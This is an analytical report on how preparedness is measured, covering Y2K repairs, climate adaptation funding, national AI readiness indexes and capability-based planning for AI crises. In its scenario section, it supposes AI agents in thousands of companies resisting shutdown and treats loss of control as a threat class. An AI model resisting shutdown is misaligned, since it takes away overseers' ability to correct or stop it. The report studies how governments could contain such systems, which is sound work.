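| December 1999 | 99.9% |

The first and last figures come from OMB's *11th Quarterly Report* (1999), which put the total cost to the federal government at $8.38 billion. Publishing the figures made it easy to see which agencies were late. The government's deadline for all critical systems was March 1999, and GAO (1999) reported that 11 agencies had missed it.

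One weakness of the percentages is that agencies decided which systems were critical. Route Fifty's *As SBA finishes date code work, OMB lauds federal 2000 progress* (1998) reported that agencies had cut the list of critical systems by 647 since September, to 6,696. It fell to 6,399 by February 1999, according to Nextgov's *OMB report* (1999), and to 6,175 by December. If the list had stayed at its September 1998 total of 7,343, the 6,167 systems ready at the end would have made up 84 per cent of it. That figure is pessimistic because agencies may have had good reason to retire systems or stop calling them critical, and they had also finished more than 97 per cent of their less important systems.

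The agencies also reported on their own work, and GAO reviewed it separately. Its *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* describes uneven progress, with some agencies at high risk of not finishing in time. People who saw the same reports still disagreed. In late 1998, an OMB official thought the government's grades were improving, but Representative Steve Horn, who issued report cards to the agencies, gave the government a D, the same grade as in August.

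Counting ready computer systems also made the government's services look readier than they were. In December 1999, 99.9 per cent of critical systems were ready, but only 30 of the 43 programmes that OMB considered most important to the public, or 70 per cent, had passed an end-to-end test. The states ran ten of the other 13, such as Medicaid and food stamps. A fault in a state's computer could make a family miss a payment even if the federal computers worked. Agencies therefore also wrote contingency plans, which specified what would trigger them and how staff would keep essential work going.

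Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Federal officials called the result "a major managerial accomplishment", according to Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Declares Y2K Rollover a Success* (2000), but many people concluded that the danger had never been real. The value of the repairs is a difference:

value of repairs = damage without repairs − damage with repairs

Y2K caused little damage after the repairs, but nobody could observe how much it would have caused without them, so a successful repair looked the same as a false alarm. John Koskinen, who led the federal Y2K effort, told American RadioWorks' *Separating Hype from Reality* that he could have become a hero only if half the world had stopped and he had somehow restarted it.

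Some countries had started Y2K repairs late and done much less, yet they also had few failures. This gave sceptics a better argument than the quiet night itself. The press article *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse* offers two replies. Forecasters had assumed that other countries relied on computers as American businesses did. American companies had also paid for repairs abroad, as when Motorola helped its Asian suppliers find faults. If so, other companies' work partly protected the late starters, and comparing them with the United States understates what the repairs achieved.

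There is also direct evidence that the Y2K bug could do harm. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women from January 2000, and more than 150 of them received wrong results from a test for Down's syndrome before staff found the error in May. The software engineer Martyn Thomas (2017) argued that the repairs had made the consequences far milder than they would otherwise have been. The Sheffield case supports his view that the danger was real, but one case is not enough to tell how much damage there would have been without the repairs or whether all the money was well spent.

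### The Adaptation Gap Report

The United Nations Environment Programme's (UNEP) yearly Adaptation Gap Report is the closest existing equivalent to a measure of a preparedness gap. It covers how countries plan for climate change and what they carry out, but its best-known figure is the difference between what UNEP estimates developing countries need to spend on adaptation and what richer countries provide.

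*Adaptation Gap Report 2025* (Neufeldt, Hammill and colleagues, 2025) estimated developing countries' need for climate adaptation funding in two ways. The first used computer models of sectors such as farming, health and flood protection to calculate the extra cost that climate change causes, and gave $310 billion a year by 2035. The second extrapolated from the needs that 97 countries stated in their own plans, and gave $365 billion. The close agreement is reassuring, though governments hoping for funding have a reason to state high needs.

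The 2026 edition, published on 4 November, estimates the need at $305 billion a year by 2035. International public funding was between $28.2 billion and $31.7 billion in 2024, according to Global Issues' *‘The world is not ready’* (2026). The gap is about $275 billion a year, although this compares the need in 2035 with funding in 2024. Governments agreed in 2025 to triple the funding by 2035, but that would cover only 20 to 29 per cent of the need, which inflation will have raised to about $420 billion by then.

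The size of the gap depends heavily on what UNEP includes. Down To Earth's *$305 billion needed, $28 billion delivered* reports that developing countries' governments already spend about $50 billion a year of their own on adaptation, and that counting this would cut the gap to around $225 billion. It also reports that private companies and households may need another $260 billion a year, most of which is not included in the $305 billion. Some costs are hard to classify. Air conditioning could cost developing countries more than $50 billion a year by 2035, and Neufeldt and colleagues are unsure whether to call it an adaptation to climate change or a harm from it.

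The amount needed is uncertain mainly because it depends on how much protection people want. A country could build sea walls until the next metre costs more than the damage it prevents, keep today's level of safety, or try to prevent all damage. Neufeldt and colleagues found that this choice affects the cost in 2035 much more than the speed of warming does. Costs differed by less than 10 per cent across most of the warming scenarios they compared, because past emissions have already determined most of the warming expected by then. They therefore define the gap against a goal that society sets, which makes the gap partly a political judgement.

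The estimate can also change even if the climate and the defences stay the same. UNEP's modelled need rose from $215 billion in 2023 to $310 billion in 2025, but none of the increase came from countries becoming less prepared. Of the extra $95 billion, $24 billion came from using more recent prices, $9 billion from moving the target year from 2030 to 2035, and $62 billion from new climate projections, better models and updated data.

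Adaptation funding is a convenient but poor measure of protection against climate harm. Down To Earth reports that UNEP examined 111 investments by 13 climate funds and facilities and found a strong adaptation purpose in only 15. Loans made up 55 per cent of the funding in 2024, and about half of the lending was on commercial terms, according to Mail & Guardian's *Climate adaptation funding falling far short of what countries need* (2026). Funding totals count loans and grants equally, even though countries must repay the loans with interest. It is also difficult to check whether the spending reduced harm, because many disasters go unrecorded or are only partly recorded.

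### What each method requires

| Method | Known hazard | Date | Unit of account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology assessment | Not needed, but the technology must be identifiable | Not needed | None |
| Readiness levels | Not needed, but the operating environment must be known | Not needed | Steps in a fixed order |
| Year 2000 count | A specific fault | Fixed in advance | Systems repaired |
| Adaptation gap | A known hazard and an agreed goal | A chosen target year | Money |

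AI as a whole has no single fault to repair and no fixed deadline, but some of its effects involve a specific weakness. For example, a bank regulator could count the banks that still accept a customer's voice as proof of identity and publish the share every quarter, as OMB did with computer systems. The regulator would have to set its own deadline, and criminals could exploit the weakness before then.

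The adaptation method suits an institution that already has a goal and a unit for measuring its work. The Fair Work Commission has its 12-week target and could measure its work in staff hours. If each matter takes 10 hours, then on the earlier illustrative figures of 52,500 matters a year and capacity for 44,000, the commission needs 525,000 hours and has 440,000, a gap of 85,000. If polished AI-written claims raise the average to 11 hours, the gap grows by more than 60 per cent, to 137,500 hours. A whole country has no such common unit. Money could serve as one, but it would measure what the country spends, as it does for climate adaptation.

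When nobody has demonstrated a capability yet, there is nothing to count and no known environment to test in, so technology assessment is the remaining option. The Office of Technology Assessment's forecast about the mail suggests how to use such an assessment. The forecast was good evidence that the Postal Service would eventually need to change, but poor evidence of when. The sensible response would have been to plan for a wide range of dates and track mail volume each year.

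## What national AI readiness scores measure

There is no common unit for measuring a whole country's AI readiness, so national scores convert very different statistics to one scale and average them. The scores are easy to compare, but most measure something other than the ability to handle harm from AI.

### How the IMF builds its index

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which monitors national economies and lends to governments in difficulty, produces one of the best-known scores. The IMF's *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)* rates 174 countries as of 2023 on a scale from 0 to 1. It has four dimensions, each with its own list of indicators:

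| Dimension | Entries | Examples | Weight of each entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital infrastructure | 10 | Internet users, fixed telephone lines, postal reliability | 2.5% |
| Human capital and labour market policies | 11 | Education levels, digital skills, social protection | 2.3% |
| Innovation and economic integration | 6 | Research spending, tariffs, free movement of capital and people | 4.2% |
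| Regulation and ethics | 2 | How well the law adapts to digital business, government effectiveness and accountability | 12.5% |

The weights in the last column assume that each entry in the IMF's list counts once within its dimension.

The calculation has three steps. The IMF first converts each indicator to a scale from 0 to 1, using the lowest and highest values among all the countries:

score = (x − min) / (max − min)

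For example, if countries have between 0 and 60 telephone lines per 100 people, a country with 15 lines per 100 people scores 0.25. The IMF averages the indicators within each dimension, then averages the four dimensions. A country with dimension scores of 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.7 gets an overall score of 0.55.

Simple averages give some indicators far more influence than others. A country that moves from 0.25 to 0.75 on telephone lines gains 0.0125 on the whole index. The same improvement in how well its law adapts to digital business, which is measured by an opinion survey, adds 0.0625, five times as much. The IMF also tried a statistical method that derives the weights from how the indicators vary together, and got equivalent results. However, that method still weights the four dimensions equally, so it does not test the heavy weight on the two regulatory indicators.

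Missing data make the scores somewhat uncertain. Since December 2024, the IMF has withheld a dimension score when fewer than a quarter of that dimension's variables are available. A country could therefore get a digital infrastructure score from only three of the ten variables.

The IMF includes postal reliability because delivering parcels on time takes good logistics, digital technology and skilled workers, which also help a country adopt AI. It includes tariffs because low tariffs make foreign technology easier to get. These indicators are plausible signs that companies will be able to use AI, but they don't show whether a tribunal can decide more claims.

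A few entries concern the ability to absorb harm, such as social protection and retraining programmes for workers who lose their jobs. Others may reward changes that speed up the use of AI but weaken protection for the people it affects. For example, countries score higher if individual firms set wages, because firms can then adjust quickly to new technology. The IMF adds that centralised bargaining could also help, by promoting retraining and protecting workers' rights.

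The IMF describes its index as a measure of readiness to adopt AI, and says that nobody yet knows what institutions an economy needs to integrate AI. Because several indicators record people's perceptions, the IMF wants governments to use the index to find areas for improvement, not "for ranking purposes".

### Why a relative score cannot detect a worldwide gap

The IMF's formula compares each country only with other countries. If the courts of countries A, B and C can clear 20, 60 and 100 cases a day, the countries score 0, 0.5 and 1. If all three double their capacity, the scores stay the same.

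Growth in demand has no effect on the scores either. Suppose that each country originally gets 50 new cases a day, and that AI raises this to 500:

| Country | Cases cleared a day | Score | Capacity ÷ demand, 50 new cases | Capacity ÷ demand, 500 new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| B | 60 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.12 |
| C | 100 | 1 | 2.0 | 0.20 |

When the ratio is below 1, the backlog grows. B and C could keep up at first, but no country can after the increase. C still has a perfect score, even though its courts clear only a fifth of the new cases.

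The same thing happens with any change that multiplies every country's value by the same positive number *a* and adds the same amount *b*:

((ax + b) − (a·min + b)) / ((a·max + b) − (a·min + b)) = (x − min) / (max − min)

Both *a* and *b* cancel, so the score is the same before and after.

A country's score can also fall when nothing in that country has changed. If C raises its capacity from 100 to 180 cases, B's score drops from 0.5 to 0.25, even though B's courts still clear as many cases as before.

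A simple fix for part of the problem is to keep using the first year's minimum and maximum. When all three countries double their capacity, their scores then rise to 0.25, 1.25 and 2.25. But the tenfold growth in cases still has no effect on the scores, because the formula does not include demand. To detect a gap, a score has to compare capacity with demand, as the last two columns of the table do, and that requires choosing a particular institution and kind of work.

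Relative scores suit an index of adoption, because they show a finance minister where the country trails its neighbours. But a score of 0.8 does not mean that a country is 80 per cent ready for AI.

### How much the index adds to a measure of development

Many of the IMF's indicators would suit an index of general development. *Beyond the AI Divide* (Mandon, 2025), a World Bank working paper, tested how closely the IMF's scores follow *economic complexity*, a measure of how varied and sophisticated a country's exports and research are. Among 125 countries, complexity accounted for 79 per cent of the variation in scores, or 70 per cent when countries were weighted by population.

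Mandon also tried to predict the scores from 67 historical, political and economic characteristics. The method assigns each characteristic a probability of belonging in the best prediction. Life expectancy in 1960 had the highest probability, at 99.8 per cent. The frequency of revolutions and coups, which was associated with lower scores, had a probability of 69 per cent. Since the strongest predictor dates from 1960, the index must largely reflect differences between countries that are much older than modern AI.

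These correlations do not show that the index is wrong. Rich countries with skilled workers probably can adopt AI more easily, so any good measure of readiness to adopt it would correlate with development. But if you already know how developed a country is, you will learn fairly little from its score. The index adds the most information among the 69 middle-income countries, where complexity accounted for only 45 per cent of the variation.

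Mandon treats the unexplained part of a country's score as a sign of good policy. A country is an "overperformer" if it scores above both the prediction and the typical score for its income group. Singapore, which has the highest IMF score, is an overperformer, and Rwanda is the only low-income country that is. The United States is not an overperformer because its score is close to the one predicted from its economy.

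A country can beat its predicted score for reasons other than AI policy. Kazakhstan exports mainly oil, gas and minerals, which lowers its economic complexity and therefore its predicted score, so it could overperform whatever its AI policy. Mandon also warns that China may be more innovative than its score suggests, because the index deducts points for trade barriers and limits on the movement of capital and people. The comparison does not measure whether overperformers cope better when AI causes harm.

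### Readiness of governments to use AI

According to Mandon, the Government AI Readiness Index from the British consulting firm Oxford Insights assesses how prepared governments are to use AI in public services. It covers 188 countries and rates government, the technology sector, and data and infrastructure, according to a comparison in *The Sentience Readiness Index* (Rost, 2026).

This purpose is closer to institutional preparedness than the IMF's is, because AI tools can raise an institution's capacity. But a measure of readiness to use those tools would show a gap only if someone also measured how fast work was reaching the institution.

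The OECD.AI Index measures how far countries have put into practice the principles for trustworthy AI that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted in 2019. A country can follow these principles closely and still have too few judges.

The same country can therefore score differently on the three indexes without any of them being wrong. A country with fast internet and a slow civil service may score well on the IMF index and badly on the Oxford Insights one.

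### An assessment of readiness for frontier AI risks

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November, is the assessment that comes closest to rating preparedness for harm. It examines how ready 24 countries are to deal with risks from the most capable AI models and the systems built on them, excluding military uses. The World Internet Conference is an international organisation based in Beijing.

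Zeng Yi of Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance led the report with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge. The writing group came from the conference and from Chinese research institutions. Contributors also included Chinese technology companies such as Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, and European organisations such as the British Standards Institution and SaferAI. Some contributors had an interest in the result, because China is one of the 24 countries and some indicators use company documents as evidence. The report gives no overall country scores or rankings, which reduces the temptation to favour anyone, and it publishes its criteria in enough detail for outsiders to check them.

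#### How the tiers work

The assessment has six dimensions, divided into 22 indicators and then into 130 yes-or-no facts. Researchers looked for evidence of each fact in public documents, such as laws, official announcements and membership lists. Laws and institutions counted only if they existed on 31 August 2026, and actions such as investigations counted only if they took place between January 2024 and that date.

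The facts determine which of five tiers, from S at the top to D, a country gets on each indicator. For the reporting of AI incidents, the rules are:

| Tier | What a country needs |
|---|---|
| S | An official reporting channel, a legal duty to report, a way to share reports, published records of handling specific incidents, and either coverage of near misses or official responses to incidents listed in public databases |
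| A | A channel, a legal duty and published records of handling |
| B | A channel, a duty or a way to share reports, or else both records of handling and official responses |
| C | Either records of handling or official responses |
| D | The country does not qualify for any higher tier |

A country gets the highest tier it qualifies for, regardless of how many of the six facts are true of it. For example, a country with a channel, a legal duty, coverage of near misses and a way to share reports has four of the six, but gets a B because it has never published a record of handling an incident. A country with only a channel, a legal duty and one published record gets an A. The rule favors evidence that someone has used the system, which is more informative than a count of documents.

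These criteria are fixed, unlike the IMF's minimum and maximum. If all 24 countries set up working systems for reporting incidents, all 24 would move up in the assessment.

#### Results by dimension

The World Internet Conference calls a country's arrangements "relatively stable" if they reach tier S or A. The table gives the share of all the ratings in each dimension that did so:

| Dimension | Share in tier S or A | Most common stable arrangement |
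|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51% | Setting and updating standards (16 countries) |
| Risk monitoring, early warning and response | 44% | Identifying and monitoring risks (16 countries) |
| Coordinated governance and capacity building | 41% | Taking part in international bodies (14 countries) |
| Verification and compliance | 36% | Disclosure and transparency reports (10 countries) |
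| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% | Safety research (11 countries) |
| Accountability and ecosystem governance | 27% | Rules for AI agents (about a third of countries) |

On eight of the 22 indicators, fewer than 30 per cent of countries had stable arrangements:

| Indicator | Countries with stable arrangements, of 24 |
|---|---|
| Controls on deploying AI, including the power to suspend it | 5 |
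| Governance of data, supply chains and open-source models | 5 |
| Reporting of incidents and near misses | 6 |
| Registering AI systems, auditing them and detecting anomalies | 6 |
| Legal division of responsibilities for AI | About a quarter |
| Government resources and capacity to carry out AI governance | 7 |
| Sharing risk information and holding exercises across borders | 7 |
| Mutual recognition of certificates and cross-border enforcement | Fewer than 30% |

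Countries are better at writing standards and attending international meetings than at finding out about incidents or stopping a dangerous system. About 40 per cent of countries had stable arrangements for responding to incidents and learning from them. A country without incident reports may notice a problem late, and one that cannot suspend a system has to wait for the system's maker to act.

High-income countries were more ready than the others. The upper-middle-income group and the poorest group had similar results, but the poorest group included only Egypt, Ethiopia and India, so the comparison is weak evidence about poorer countries in general.

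#### Why some indicators look worse than others

Part of the pattern comes from the criteria. To reach tier A for standards, a country needs a published national standard, which can be an exact copy of an international one. It must also take part in the relevant international committee and have one supporting arrangement, such as a work plan. Sixteen countries reached tier A.

To reach tier A for controls on deployment, a country must have actually suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system since 2024, so a country that has strong powers but has had no reason to use them cannot get above B. Only five countries reached tier A or S, but this does not show that the other 19 could not stop a dangerous system. Incident reporting has the same problem, because a country where nobody has reported an incident has no record of handling one.

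The search for evidence also favours countries that publish a lot, because the researchers recorded a "no" whenever they found no evidence of an arrangement. The World Internet Conference says that a "no" does not prove the arrangement is missing, and that it chose the 24 countries partly because public information about them was available. A country with a secretive but capable cyber agency may therefore look less prepared than it is.

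The way ratings count regional and local law can make readiness look more widespread than it is. European Union regulations count separately for France, Germany and Italy, so one law can improve three countries' ratings. Rules made by a single state or province can also count towards a country's tier, so a strict law in California could improve the United States' rating without protecting anyone in Texas.

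#### Arrangements on paper

The assessment records whether arrangements exist and, for some indicators, whether anyone has used them. It does not test how well they work. For example, an emergency exercise counts if it took place, even if participants failed to contain the simulated incident. Showing how well a plan works requires scenario tests.

Fixed criteria also leave out demand, as the IMF's formula does. Suppose an office that handles ten incident reports a month starts receiving 1,000. The office would be overwhelmed but would keep its tier A, because the country would still have a channel, a legal duty and a published record.

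None of the indicators covers the workload of tribunals, schools or hospitals. Australia is one of the 24 countries, for example, but the workload of its Fair Work Commission is not measured. For slow social harms, such as effects on jobs and education, the report points to indicators of legal responsibility, training and public participation. These may help a country discuss the problem, but they do not measure whether the country could retrain people who lose their jobs.

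The assessment is therefore most useful as a list of missing arrangements. A government that learns it has no legal duty to report AI incidents knows what to fix, but it would not know that from an IMF score of 0.6.

### A score for artificial sentience

A country's readiness score depends on which development it is preparing for. In the Sentience Readiness Index, Rost rates 31 jurisdictions on how prepared they are for the possibility that AI systems could feel pleasure or suffering, and so deserve moral consideration. Rost takes no position in the index on whether any system can have these feelings.

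The index has six categories. Policy and the readiness of professions each count for 20 per cent of the score, and institutions, research, public discussion and the ability to adapt each count for 15. Experts assigned the scores with help from large language models. Britain came first with 49 points out of 100, and no jurisdiction was rated above "Partially Prepared". Research was the strongest category everywhere and professional readiness the weakest.

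Part of Britain's lead comes from the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022, which set up a committee to examine how government policy affects animals that can feel. That committee could be a model for one on AI. The law would not directly raise Britain's score in the IMF's index, and fast internet would do little to help a country decide whether a chatbot can suffer.

Scores from the two indexes cannot be compared with each other. Britain's 49 points come from experts' judgements of how prepared it is, while an IMF score of 0.49 would describe its position relative to other countries. Rost also calls the expert-rated index preliminary and wants more experts to check the ratings.

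A readiness score is much easier to dispute when it names a specific development than when it covers "AI" in general, because almost any sign of a well-run country seems relevant to general readiness. When the development is named, a critic can say that an animal welfare committee would not help with AI, and Rost would have to explain why it would.

### What large companies disclose

National scores mainly cover governments, but employers and banks also have to prepare for AI. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that large companies recognise the risks. They had also run the expert survey that rated 24 AI risks by severity, so they could compare the risks companies mention with the experts' ratings.

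The study covered the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random sample of 100 from the next 900. The researchers collected 539 public documents, including an annual report from every company. A language model marked passages that acknowledged any of the 24 risks, and people reviewed the results. A company got credit for recognising that a risk existed or was relevant, even if it described no response.

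Of the 100 largest companies, 32 per cent acknowledged no AI risk. For the largest 1,000, the estimate is 62 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 54 to 70 per cent. Discrimination was the risk mentioned most often, by 41 per cent of the largest 100, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 35 per cent and fraud at 29 per cent. Only 7 per cent mentioned governance failure, the category closest to the preparedness gap, and 3 per cent mentioned inequality and unemployment.

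Companies mentioned the risks that experts considered most severe no more often than other risks. None of the largest 100 companies acknowledged that a race between developers could lead to unsafe systems, or that AI could concentrate power, although both were among the experts' top five risks. Companies in sectors that experts considered more vulnerable to a risk were more likely to mention it, but even those in sectors rated "extremely vulnerable" failed to mention it 77 per cent of the time.

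If a company doesn't mention a risk, that is only weak evidence that it is unprepared. A bank may have an excellent fraud team and not write about it, and a bank that publishes a list of risks may do nothing about them. A single company can do little about some risks, so it may reasonably leave them out of its annual report. Saeri and colleagues therefore describe their results as a measure of disclosure, not of practice. They had to leave out OpenAI and Anthropic because neither was listed on a stock exchange. They collected most of the documents in early 2026, so some companies have probably disclosed more since.

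Of the largest 100 companies, 71 described at least one safeguard against AI risk, but they rarely said which risk it addressed. Only 68 acknowledged any of the 24 risks, so at least three described a safeguard without acknowledging a risk. Anyone trying to measure preparedness from outside cannot judge whether a safeguard is adequate without knowing which risk it addresses.

Saeri and colleagues propose that all large companies report on a small common set of risks, plus others that depend on their sector and their role in AI, and state which safeguard addresses which risk. Reporting can change behaviour, at least where there is something clear to report. After Britain required listed companies to publish their greenhouse gas emissions, those companies cut them by about 8 per cent relative to similar European firms. But exposure to AI fraud or unemployment has no agreed unit, as emissions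 do, so a company would first have to decide what to count.

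## Testing preparedness against scenarios

National readiness scores don't measure what a crisis would require, so they cannot show whether a government would cope with a particular one. In *capability-based planning*, planners describe many different crises, ask what a government would have to be able to do in each one, and look for abilities that would help in several of them. They don't have to decide which crisis is most likely. In this field, a capability is something a government can do, such as evacuating a city, rather than an ability of an AI system.

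Official risk planning more often begins with likelihood. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026*, for example, rates risks by how likely they are and how much damage they could do. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can go wrong. An influenza pandemic topped the UK's register from 2008 to 2020, so planners had foreseen the right kind of crisis, but their preparations did not allow for people who spread a virus without symptoms, as many did with COVID-19.

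### Origins in defence and homeland security

The US Department of Defense used to build much of its analysis around individual scenarios, such as a war with one particular enemy. The National Academies' *Naval Analytical Capabilities* (2005) contrasts this with capability-based planning, which it defines, following Paul Davis of the RAND Corporation, as planning under uncertainty for a wide range of challenges within a budget that forces choices. The Pentagon adopted capability-based planning in its 2001 defence review, although Davis noted that people had used similar reasoning before under other names.

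The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) then applied the method to domestic emergencies. According to GAO (2005), the White House's Homeland Security Council wrote 15 scenarios. DHS listed the tasks each would require and removed duplicates, which left more than 1,600 tasks. It identified about 300 of these as critical and grouped them into 36 capabilities. For the pandemic scenario, the critical tasks included immunising people and coordinating medical services.

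Twelve of the 15 scenarios were terrorist attacks. The others were an earthquake, a hurricane and an influenza pandemic. DHS told GAO that the council had left out events for which responders already had well-tested plans. DHS also said it had focused on consequences because the probability of an attack was so uncertain. Some state and local officials doubted that the scenarios were plausible and questioned the number of terrorism scenarios.

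Mengesha and colleagues say this choice skewed the list of capabilities towards terrorism. GAO's analysis suggests the effect was modest, because 30 of the 36 capabilities, such as search and rescue, were also useful in natural disasters and accidents. Most of the difference was in prevention, since intelligence can stop an attack but not an earthquake. Federal grants favoured preparing for terrorism more strongly than the list did, and local responders wanted equipment they could also use in everyday emergencies.

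Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans seven weeks after GAO published its review. A major hurricane was one of the 15 scenarios, so a missing scenario does not explain the poor response. DHS had a list of what responders should be able to do, but it did not expect the system to be fully in place until October 2008.

Testing preparedness also requires finding out which capabilities exist. In *A Methodology for a Qualitative Assessment of Target Capabilities*, von Winterfeldt and Mayank rated 37 capabilities against a single scenario, a bomb attack. States later assessed their own capabilities against several scenarios. HSToday reports that the states understood their strengths and weaknesses well, but that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had not used the results to work out what the whole country needed.

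### How the AI pilot works

Mengesha and colleagues applied the method to AI in the summer of 2026. Their pilot covers four classes of threat: loss of control over AI systems, the use of AI to concentrate power, biological threats, and cyberattacks. If planners simply pick the crises that worry them most, the collection will reflect their fears. The team therefore chose scenarios by a fixed scheme, in which each class has three axes and each axis has two options:

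| Threat class | First axis | Second axis | Third axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Few or many have access to the AI | Tangible or intangible harm | AI has or has not begun to improve itself |
| Power concentration | Intended or unintended | Authorised or unauthorised user | AI acts alone or a person approves |
| Biological | Intended or unintended | Authorised or unauthorised user | Few or many have access to the AI |
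| Cyber | Intended or unintended | Few or many have access to the AI | AI acts alone or a person approves |

Three axes with two options each give eight combinations per class. In the biological class, one combination is an unintended event involving an authorised user and a model that few people have, such as a licensed laboratory accidentally making a dangerous virus. Planners thinking only about terrorists might have left this scenario out. When several scenarios fitted the same combination, the team took the most severe one. Four classes should give 32 scenarios, but the team's full matrix has 28, and the team counts 29 in one of its comparisons.

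The team described each government capability as a function applied to a target. For example, "contain × deployment" means a government can cut off an AI system that is already in use. Other targets include computing power, AI models and infrastructure. The resulting list has 65 capabilities, and the team does not claim it is complete.

Raters judge each capability in each scenario on three yes-or-no gates and two three-point scales:

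| Criterion | What the rater decides |
|---|---|
| Applicable | Does the scenario create a need for this capability? |
| Deployable | Could a competent government use it in time without having prepared? |
| Necessary | Would the response fail without it because nothing could replace it? |
| Effectiveness | From 1 (no noticeable difference) to 3 (changes the course of the crisis) |
| Externalities | From 1 (costs only money and effort) to 3 (harm that lasts for years or falls on people who were barely at risk) |

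If a capability is not applicable, raters leave the rest blank.

The ratings depend on when the government acts, so the team set rules for timing. Raters divide the scenario into stages and find the earliest one at which the need exists, a well-meaning government would know about it and agree to act, and the action could reach its target. They rate effectiveness, necessity and externalities at that stage. They assess the deployable gate at the last stage before waiting makes the action less effective or more harmful, which gives a government that starts unprepared some time to improvise.

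### One capability in four scenarios

The following scenarios and ratings are invented, and capability is contain × deployment. Severity also has three levels: national (1), global catastrophe (2) and existential (3).

| Scenario | Severity | Applicable | Deployable | Necessary | Effectiveness | Externalities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents working in thousands of companies begin to resist shutdown | 3 | Yes | No | Yes | 3 | 2 |
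| A company's owners secretly make its chatbot favour one party before an election | 1 | Yes | No | No | 2 | 3 |
| A terrorist designs a virus with a model on a home computer | 2 | No | – | – | – | – |
| Criminals use a commercial AI service to attack hospitals | 1 | Yes | Yes | No | 2 | 1 |

In the election scenario, cutting off the chatbot would also hurt businesses and clinics abroad that rely on it, so externalities get the worst rating. In the biological scenario, there is no service to cut off. In the hospital scenario, the AI company already works with the police and can close the criminals' accounts within hours.

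A decision rule turns the ratings into a count. Mengesha and colleagues use five:

| Rule | Conditions | Scenarios that qualify |
|---|---|---|
| No-regret | Applicable, effectiveness at least 2, externalities at most 2 | 2 of 4 |
| Decisive-only | Effectiveness 3, externalities at most 2 | 1 of 4 |
| Do-no-harm | Effectiveness at least 2, externalities 1 | 1 of 4 |
| Load-bearing | Necessary, effectiveness at least 2 | 1 of 4 |
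| Worst-case | Necessary, effectiveness at least 2, severity 3 | 1 of 4 |

The capability applies in three scenarios, but an unprepared government could use it in only one. To use it in the other two, a government would have to prepare, for example by passing a law that lets officials order a shutdown.

A single judgement can change these counts. If a rater thought that shutting down the agents would severely harm the companies' customers, the no-regret count would fall from two to one. The choice of scenarios matters just as much. If a second attack on hospitals replaced the home-made virus, the no-regret count would rise to three, although the capability would be no more useful than before. As Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge, leaving out probabilities does not remove the need to weigh scenarios, because it gives each one equal weight.

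The name "no-regret" is also too strong. The rule counts scenarios where a capability helps but not those where it does severe harm, so a government could still regret using the capability in the election scenario.

### What the pilot found

Mengesha and colleagues did the ratings themselves, covering only 13 of the 65 capabilities and rating each at most twice. The full matrix would have 1,820 pairs of capability and scenario, each needing up to five judgements from every rater. They call their results preliminary, and the results are better evidence about the method than about any government's preparedness.

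Governments could generally improvise only one of the 13 capabilities. In the loss-of-control class, 62 per cent of the ratings showed a need that an unprepared government could not meet, compared with 57 per cent for power concentration, 38 per cent for biological threats and 36 per cent for cyberattacks. Health services and cybersecurity agencies already do some of what the biological and cyber scenarios require, while few institutions have any experience of an AI system that resists control.

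Some loss-of-control scenarios required as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities, with no substitute for any of them. Mengesha and colleagues infer that lacking any one of them would make the whole response fail. If a government had a 90 per cent chance of possessing each of the 12, and these chances were independent, its chance of having them all would be only 28 per cent. But real responses often fail only in part, and a yes-or-no test gives the same score to a response that saves half the people at risk as to one that saves nobody.

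Two capabilities, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked near the top under most decision rules. If a larger study confirmed this, a government could start building them before deciding how much risk to accept. But some of the agreement between rules follows from how they are defined. Any scenario that passes the decisive-only or do-no-harm rule also passes the no-regret rule, and the worst-case rule is a stricter version of the load-bearing rule.

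The order was different under the decisive-only rule. Mobilising institutions passed in one of 28 scenarios (4 per cent), while cutting off deployed systems passed in nine (32 per cent). Coordination seems to help in many crises but rarely to be decisive.

The pilot also suggested that preparing for the worst cases might require only a few additional capabilities. When the team compared existential scenarios with global catastrophes, four capabilities, all concerning containment, were needed only in the existential ones. One of these was cutting off deployed systems. But that capability was decisive in nine scenarios, and the team rated only seven as existential. It may therefore be useful in less extreme crises too, or the other scenarios may be cyber ones, whose severity the team had not yet rated.

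The scenarios may also assume fast progress in AI. The team compared them with five possible worlds in 2030 described by Britain's Government Office for Science. Every scenario could occur in at least two of these worlds, but few fitted the one called "Slow Burn". Someone who expects AI to spread slowly would have reason to choose different scenarios.

### The UK's National Capabilities Assessment

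Britain already tests its general readiness in a similar way. The National Capabilities Assessment examines how well the government could handle reasonable worst-case scenarios, meaning the worst plausible form of each risk. *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) reports that the 2026 assessment covered all 23 of the government's response capabilities. For the first time, a dedicated red team also looked for flaws in the assessment.

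The Cabinet Office says the government is acting on the findings. The assessment is internal, which limits its value to outsiders who want to know how ready Britain is. A separate assessment of local emergency planning, covering subjects such as cyberattacks, telecoms and water supply, found gaps between local and national plans.

The Cabinet Office discusses AI under longer-term challenges, such as effects on jobs and social trust. Mengesha and colleagues say that the UK classes AI as a chronic risk, which makes the National Capabilities Assessment the government's only current way to prepare for a sudden AI crisis. They found no body responsible for working out which capabilities the government would need across departments in such a crisis. A cyberattack that used AI might still get attention as a cyberattack, because the risk register already includes attacks on critical infrastructure.

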